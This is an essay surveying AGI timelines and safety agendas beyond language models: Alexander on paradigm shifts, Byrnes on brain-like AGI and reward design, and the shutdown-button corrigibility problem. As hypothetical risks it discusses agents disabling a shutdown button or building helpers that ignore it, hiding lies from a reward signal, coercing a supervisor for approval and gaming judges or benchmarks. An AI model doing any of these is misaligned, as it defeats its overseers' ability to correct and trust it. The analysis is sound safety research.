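For predictions about AGI, why a model is low-risk matters more than the finding that it is. If the model is harmless because it is well aligned, its developers have some reason to hope that the same methods will work on its successor. But if it just isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens as models improve and is gone by the time anyone builds AGI. This argument resembles Ruthenis's claim that safety and limited ability go together, but it doesn't depend on his view that language models can never become AGI.

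Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A model could therefore score well because it is aligned, because it is too weak to undermine control, or because it was trained to do well on the benchmark, and only the first would be encouraging about AGI.

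### Would a new paradigm bring much delay?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if language models cannot become AGI, safety researchers should not count on extra years to run better experiments. Besides the estimate from Lindy's law, he gives two reasons to expect little delay.

One reason is that developers have already built the computing power. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. A company that found a new paradigm in 2030 could immediately give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. The other reason is that companies have little incentive to switch while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would spend a few confusing months trying alternatives researchers had already proposed,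 then continue from about where language models had stopped.

Lindy's law can also show how much the time needed for scaling matters. The table applies the law to an advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old. If such an advance takes a year to scale up, it must appear within four years to be ready in five, and the chance of that is 4 / (9 + 4).

| Time needed to scale up | Chance that it is ready within 5 years | Chance that it is ready within 10 years |
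|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4/13, or 31% | 9/18, or 50% |
| 5 years, as with the transformer | 0% | 5/14, or 36% |

Alexander's claim about scaling therefore matters a great deal over five years and less over ten. It is plausible, since developers in 2017 had nothing like today's data centres, but a new method may not be able to use those data centres efficiently. Even the full-bandwidth transformer, a fairly small design change, was harder to train in parallel. An agent that learned by acting in the physical world might spend much of its time waiting for the results of its actions, and extra chips would not shorten the wait.

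Alexander's two reasons are also in tension. If companies neglect the alternatives for as long as language models improve, those alternatives may be immature when companies need them. Researchers elsewhere could develop them in the meantime, as Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence is trying to do. But Lindy's law only estimates when the next advance of a given size will come, and one such advance might not be enough for AGI.

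Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and later AI systems themselves, to make new paradigms arrive sooner than Lindy's law implies. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, offers some support. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR measured progress on well-specified tests, and inventing a paradigm is among the least well-specified kinds of research. AI may therefore speed up the testing of new ideas more than it helps people think of them.

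Alexander's argument is a good answer to the claim that AGI must be decades away because it needs a new paradigm. It is less convincing as evidence that switching paradigms would cause almost no delay. The weaker conclusion is enough for safety planning, because even a moderate chance of a quick transition means researchers can't rely on having time to start again.

A quick transition to a new paradigm would also leave researchers with less to study. They had years to examine weak language models before dangerous ones appeared, but the first full-scale system of a new paradigm might already be as capable as the best language models. Smaller prototypes would exist, but perhaps for only a few months, and the company that built them might keep them private.

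Suppose AGI arrives 18 months after the first convincing demonstration of a new paradigm, and researchers need 12 months to design a set of safety experiments and six months to run it. They would get their results just as AGI arrived, with no time to act on them. If they already had designs that worked on unfamiliar systems, they would have a year to fix what they found. Short timelines therefore make it more valuable to rehearse experiments now on unusual systems such as the warehouse agent, and to make language models trustworthy enough to help when a new paradigm appears. They also strengthen the case for work like Byrnes's, which studies how to align a different kind of AGI before anyone knows how to build it.

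## Safety research that does not start from language models

Some safety researchers don't expect language models to become AGI, or don't want their work to depend on it. Steven Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, studies how to make brain-like AGI safe and hopes nobody builds it before solving that problem. Researchers in agent foundations try to prove things about any capable agent, however its developers made it. Both agendas could stay useful if developers move on from language models, but their main ideas are much harder to test.

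### The system Byrnes expects

By "brain-like AGI", Byrnes means an AI that uses the brain's algorithmic tricks to do what people and societies do, such as inventing language and science from scratch. It would not have to copy individual neurons or share human drives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he places it in the family of model-based reinforcement learning, closer to MuZero than to a language model. (MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance.)

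Such a system has four main parts:

- A world model, learned from experience, predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from the system's own actions.
- A value function, also learned, estimates how well each situation is likely to turn out.
- A planner looks for actions that should lead to highly valued situations.
- A reward function scores what actually happens. Programmers write it in advance.

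The value function learns by comparing its estimates with what comes later. A common rule is

new value = old value + step size × (reward + value of next situation − old value)

Suppose an agent gives "phone the customer" a value of 2. The call earns no reward itself but leads to a situation with a value of 6. With a step size of 0.5, the new value is 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 6 − 2) = 4. Over many experiences, this rule passes credit back from rewards to the actions that led to them. The agent's preferences depend on these learned values, so the reward function influences them only through the rewards it has given so far.

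Byrnes assigns these parts to regions of the brain in his online series, whose latest revision he summarises in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* On his account, the cortex learns a world model from scratch, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He thinks even compassion and a sense of justice ultimately come from that reward function.

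### Why he thinks language models will fall short

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes states without argument that language models will never reach superintelligence. His reasons appear in other posts and start from his view that language models get most of their ability by imitating people. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he expects them to do well where they have human work to copy or where a computer can check the answers, and best where they have both, as in debugging software. He considers it unproven that checkable answers alone would let a model master a subject far from anything people have thought about.

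*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) makes the narrower claim that imitating people who can keep learning cannot give a model the same ability. Developers might still add that ability by repeatedly retraining a model on new data, but the learning would then come from the retraining program. The paper leaves open whether this would work.

Steven Byrnes's usual example of what language models can't do is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects them to keep improving in other ways. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he regrets having said that they would "plateau", and compares them to chess engines, which still get better at chess.

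Other researchers share his doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several who have left frontier companies to work on alternatives, including Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta. But according to the article, there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

### A small project and a sudden jump

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to look irrelevant to AGI until shortly before it produces superintelligence. His guesses differ greatly from what most researchers in the field expect.

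| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time this would take | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware needed to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics chip |
| Training time from random weights to the level of an adult | A couple of weeks |
| Arrival | Probably 5 to 25 years from now, though he holds this loosely |

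Byrnes reads *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, as allowing millions of person-years of research for the same gap in ability. His own figure is much lower because he thinks the difficulty comes at a different stage. Language models gain human knowledge early on through imitation, and the hard part is going beyond it. A brain-like system starts with nothing, so most of the work goes into reaching human level. Similarly, AlphaZero took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled player, but little more to make strongly superhuman. Once a brain-like system reached human level, developers could improve it by making it larger and faster, or by running many copies that share what they learn.

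This kind of takeoff doesn't require AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI / difficulty of improving it

People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think effort will grow even faster than difficulty. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will drop once someone finds the right paradigm. If it fell to a hundredth of what it was, the same researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast.

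Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes the main argument against such jumps: if greater speed, size and copying are easy gains, developers will use them early to make up for a weaker system's faults, and progress will be smooth. Byrnes replies that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove and keeps a system from superintelligence but still lets it do impressive things, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is weak evidence about a paradigm nobody has seen, because engineers often discover bottlenecks only when they run into them.

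The hardware guess also affects who could build a superintelligence. If one chip is enough, tens of thousands of groups could train one, and governments could not control this by watching data centres. If training took a whole data centre, a few large companies would probably control the technology, even if the jump were just as sudden.

A jump this large would also rule out using each generation of models to align the next. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI able to help with alignment research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which by then would need only a little more work.

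### Which reward function?

If Byrnes is right about the system, programmers will have to decide what to reward. He calls for research on this question in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A reward function is a tiny part of the code, but it has an enormous effect. AlphaZero learns to win at Othello if it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and it becomes an expert at losing if the programmers swap the two numbers. Byrnes claims that a powerful AGI with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody knows the right one. When asked, he puts the chance of doom at about 90%.

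A reward function can respond only to what it detects, so programmers who want to penalise lying can penalise only the lies that are caught. Suppose a lie gains an agent 10 points, the penalty for getting caught is 50 points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. Lying then gains the agent 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 points on average. A large enough penalty would remove this incentive to lie, but it would also give the agent more reason to get better at hiding its lies.

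Byrnes considers other candidates for the reward in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026). If the reward comes from a supervisor pressing an "approve" button, the AGI could score highly by threatening the supervisor's family. If a trained model acts as the judge, the AGI will look for strange inputs that fool it. A harmless version of the problem arose when a student used simulated evolution to produce a program for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents crashed.

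The learned value function can also go wrong. If part of the reward function has never been triggered, the AGI has learned no desire connected with it, so a sufficiently self-aware AGI might delete that part of its code before it ever has an effect.

Byrnes looks to people for a solution. In his view, human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people care about at least some others. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof of a suitable reward function. He has spent years trying to work out how the brain produces these instincts and has published hypotheses about two components, "sympathy reward" and "approval reward". He says these hypotheses need much more experimental data.

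Byrnes suspects that the human reward function depends partly on what a person is thinking, as well as on their visible behaviour. Such a reward function could penalise the intention to deceive even when no one detected the lie. To build one, programmers would need some way to recognise the relevant thoughts, which would probably require a limited form of interpretability. Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability by itself, because a brain-like AGI's world model could have millions of unlabelled entries that keep changing as it learns.

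### The five questions

| Does the agenda need... | Answer |
|---|---|
| models to reason through readable text? | No. The AGI could think in any form. |
| a human-text prior? | No. Byrnes assumes that the AGI gets no motives from imitating human writing, so the reward function has to supply them. |
| gradient-trained weights? | Mostly no. The AGI has to be a learning system with a reward function, but its weights can keep changing. |
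| gradual gains? | No. Researchers are supposed to finish the work before the new paradigm looks important. |
| language models to be the forerunners of AGI? | No. Brains and earlier reinforcement learning programs serve as the models instead. |

Byrnes therefore makes his own precursor assumption that AGI will resemble the brain in how it learns and what drives it. If AGI came from neither language models nor anything with a separate reward function, much of his work would not apply.

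### Disputes about the brain

Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. According to Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks it does, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably say that evolution built specialised abilities into it. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, part of the brain's efficiency comes from a very long process of natural selection, and a developer starting from random weights might need extra computation to make up for it. Takeoff would then be slower and more expensive than Byrnes expects.

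Byrnes's fallback argument is that the brain's whole design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it concerns the rest of the body. This limits how complicated the design can be, but a short design can still take a very long search to find.

Byrnes also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A person needs little instruction and about a week of practice, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years and five billion dollars. Commenters on his post object that a learner driver already has years of experience in seeing and moving, and that engineers have spent a century adapting cars, roads and signs to human abilities. This objection makes the comparison much less impressive. His example of a person learning to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours avoids part of the objection,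 although designers build those controls for people too.

Researchers also disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, as Byrnes acknowledges, partly because they define the term differently. On a broad definition, any animal that repeats what worked before is using it. That claim is easy to accept, but it provides little support for the specific design his agenda depends on.

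A more general objection is that if a simple and far more powerful paradigm existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare but gives examples of obvious ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. In 2025 he also argued that an elegant proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might exist even though a million-dollar prize had not produced any proof.

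### What the mathematics of 2026 counts for

AI settled two famous mathematical problems in 2026, which counts against Byrnes's low opinion of language models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. The counterexample was short enough to post on social media, which supports Byrnes's point that a simple answer can go unfound for a very long time. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

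In early 2026, Byrnes said that language models struggle more the further they go beyond what humans have explored. He also admitted that, if pressed for a forecast in earlier years, he would have underestimated what they could do by 2026.

In the comments on his post about imitative learning, Byrnes responded to some of the mathematical results, mainly the one on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. He argued that mathematicians can quickly understand an AI's proof because it uses concepts they already know or can find in textbooks, whereas a teenager would need years of study to follow the most advanced number theory. He concluded that the models add fairly little to a body of knowledge that people built. AlphaZero, by contrast, went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of about 72 hours.

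He also argues that reinforcement learning can achieve a lot without teaching a model new ideas. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a pretrained model can already do each step but gets it right only 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. If reinforcement learning raises the chance at each step to 95%, the chance of solving the problem rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

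One commenter objected that a small amount of training might have a disproportionately large effect. Pretraining fills a model with facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while reinforcement learning may change its goals and general methods of reasoning. Byrnes broadly agreed but replied that pretraining also affects goals.

The results of 2026 rule out the simplest version of Byrnes's view, that language models cannot make important discoveries, but not the claim that they could never build up a new field over many years. His theory also predicts that language models will do best in mathematics, because it has both a large human literature and answers that a computer can check.

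The remaining claim is much harder to test. Byrnes says he finds it tricky to turn the limitation into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models will never invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy, but only leans towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity. A theory that rules out so little in the near future gains little support when its predictions hold. Founding a billion-dollar company is a better test, because it takes years and no program can mark each decision right or wrong.

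Byrnes's agenda could still matter if he is wrong about language models, because they might invent a brain-like AGI. He expects people to do most of that work, but says the problem he studies is much the same either way.

### A shutdown button for any agent

Work in agent foundations doesn't require a forecast of the next paradigm. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. They wanted it to shut down when someone pressed a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Any new systems it built should also obey the button, and otherwise it should do its normal job.

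In their model, an agent takes a first action a, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal goal and a shutdown goal. Let p(a) be the probability that someone presses the button after action a. N(a) is the average score the agent can expect on its normal goal if nobody does, and S(a) is the score it can expect on its shutdown goal if somebody does. If the button simply switches the agent from one goal to the other, then

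expected score = (1 − p(a)) × N(a) + p(a) × S(a)

Suppose N is 10, S is 0 and p is 0.5, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. Disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. If the shutdown goal were worth more points than the normal one, the agent would try to get someone to press the button instead.

A proposed remedy, called utility indifference, is to compensate the agent for the press. Whenever someone presses the button, the agent receives an extra N(a) − S(a) points:

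expected score = (1 − p(a)) × N(a) + p(a) × (S(a) + N(a) − S(a)) = N(a)

The formula no longer includes the probability of a button press. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

The remedy is flawed because N(a) doesn't account for what happens after someone presses the button. If the agent can build a helper that ignores the button and adds 0.1 points to the normal score, it will do so, even though people could then no longer stop everything the agent had started.

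The agent can also have a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose a project is equally likely to score 10 or 0, so N, the expected score when the button isn't pressed, is 5. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, only successes go without a press, and N rises to 10. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

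### What the result assumes about the agent

This reasoning would apply equally to an agent made of neural networks, hand-written rules or something nobody has thought of, and it does not depend on any of the five assumptions about training. It does assume that the agent has a fixed utility function its designers can write down, and that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. The compensation also has to be accurate. If a press in the first example brought a total of 7 points instead of 10, leaving the button alone would be worth 8.5, and the agent would again prefer to disable it.

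Developers cannot write such a function into a language model. Whether the model resists being shut down depends on what it learned in training. A brain-like AGI would have a reward function, but rewards only train the value function, so programmers could add the compensation to the reward and still get an agent that had learned to pursue something else. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning agents do not literally maximise their reward functions, but he thinks they can still be callous.

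Theorists argue that capable agents will come to resemble the idealised agent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Someone could charge it a little for each swap until it had its original drink back and less money. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as though it maximises some utility function. This is a reason to expect consistency, but it doesn't show that designers will be able to choose the function or that the agent will care only about future outcomes. Byrnes points out that people also have preferences about things other than future outcomes, and that human societies still developed science.

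### Generality against testability

Anyone with access to a language model can test claims about language models. Byrnes can compare his ideas with brains and with simple reinforcement learning programs, but his account of social instincts concerns agents that understand other minds, which those programs don't. Anyone can check the algebra of the shutdown problem, but no experiment on a current system can show whether AGI will be the kind of agent it describes. In these cases, theories that assume less about the route to AGI are harder to test on existing systems.

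Byrnes thinks this drawback is worth accepting. In forum comments, Byrnes criticises the idea that people should start preparing for AGI when the time left equals the time preparation takes. Nobody knows either number, so they wouldn't know when to start. The next paradigm may also already exist in some obscure form. LeCun published a design for a new kind of AI in 2022, and Byrnes wrote about its alignment problem the following year, without waiting to see whether the design would work.

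He also doubts that having a dangerous system to experiment on would make the solution obvious. For decades, researchers have had reinforcement learning agents that ruthlessly pursue a score. They have usually dealt with bad behaviour by closing one loophole after another, which works while the agent is weak but hasn't produced a general solution. Theory can also reveal problems that a test would miss. For example, an experiment with a shutdown button would reveal the helper problem only if the agent could build helpers.

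The argument for studying existing systems is that experiments can correct researchers' mistaken expectations. Anthropic's researchers did not foresee how their automated researchers would cheat until they ran the experiment. Byrnes was also surprised by what language models can do. Even a correct general result may give a developer little practical guidance. The shutdown calculation, for example, shows why one remedy fails for an idealised agent, but not what to change in the next training run. If language models do become AGI, which their record in 2026 makes more plausible, practical work on them will have been the better use of time.

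The disagreement is mostly about how many people should do each kind of work. Byrnes encourages people who fear language models to work on making them safe, and he estimates that nearly everyone in the field already focuses on these models. If he is right, a few more researchers could study other routes without slowing that work much.

Some of these researchers could also connect the theory to experiments. For example, they could train a small reinforcement learning agent whose reward includes the compensation for a button press, and let it disable the button or build a helper that ignores the button. According to the algebra, an ideal agent would leave the button alone but build the helper if doing so raised its normal score. If the trained agent disabled the button anyway, the researchers would have found a problem in how an agent learns goals from the function that programmers write, a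 step the theory leaves out.
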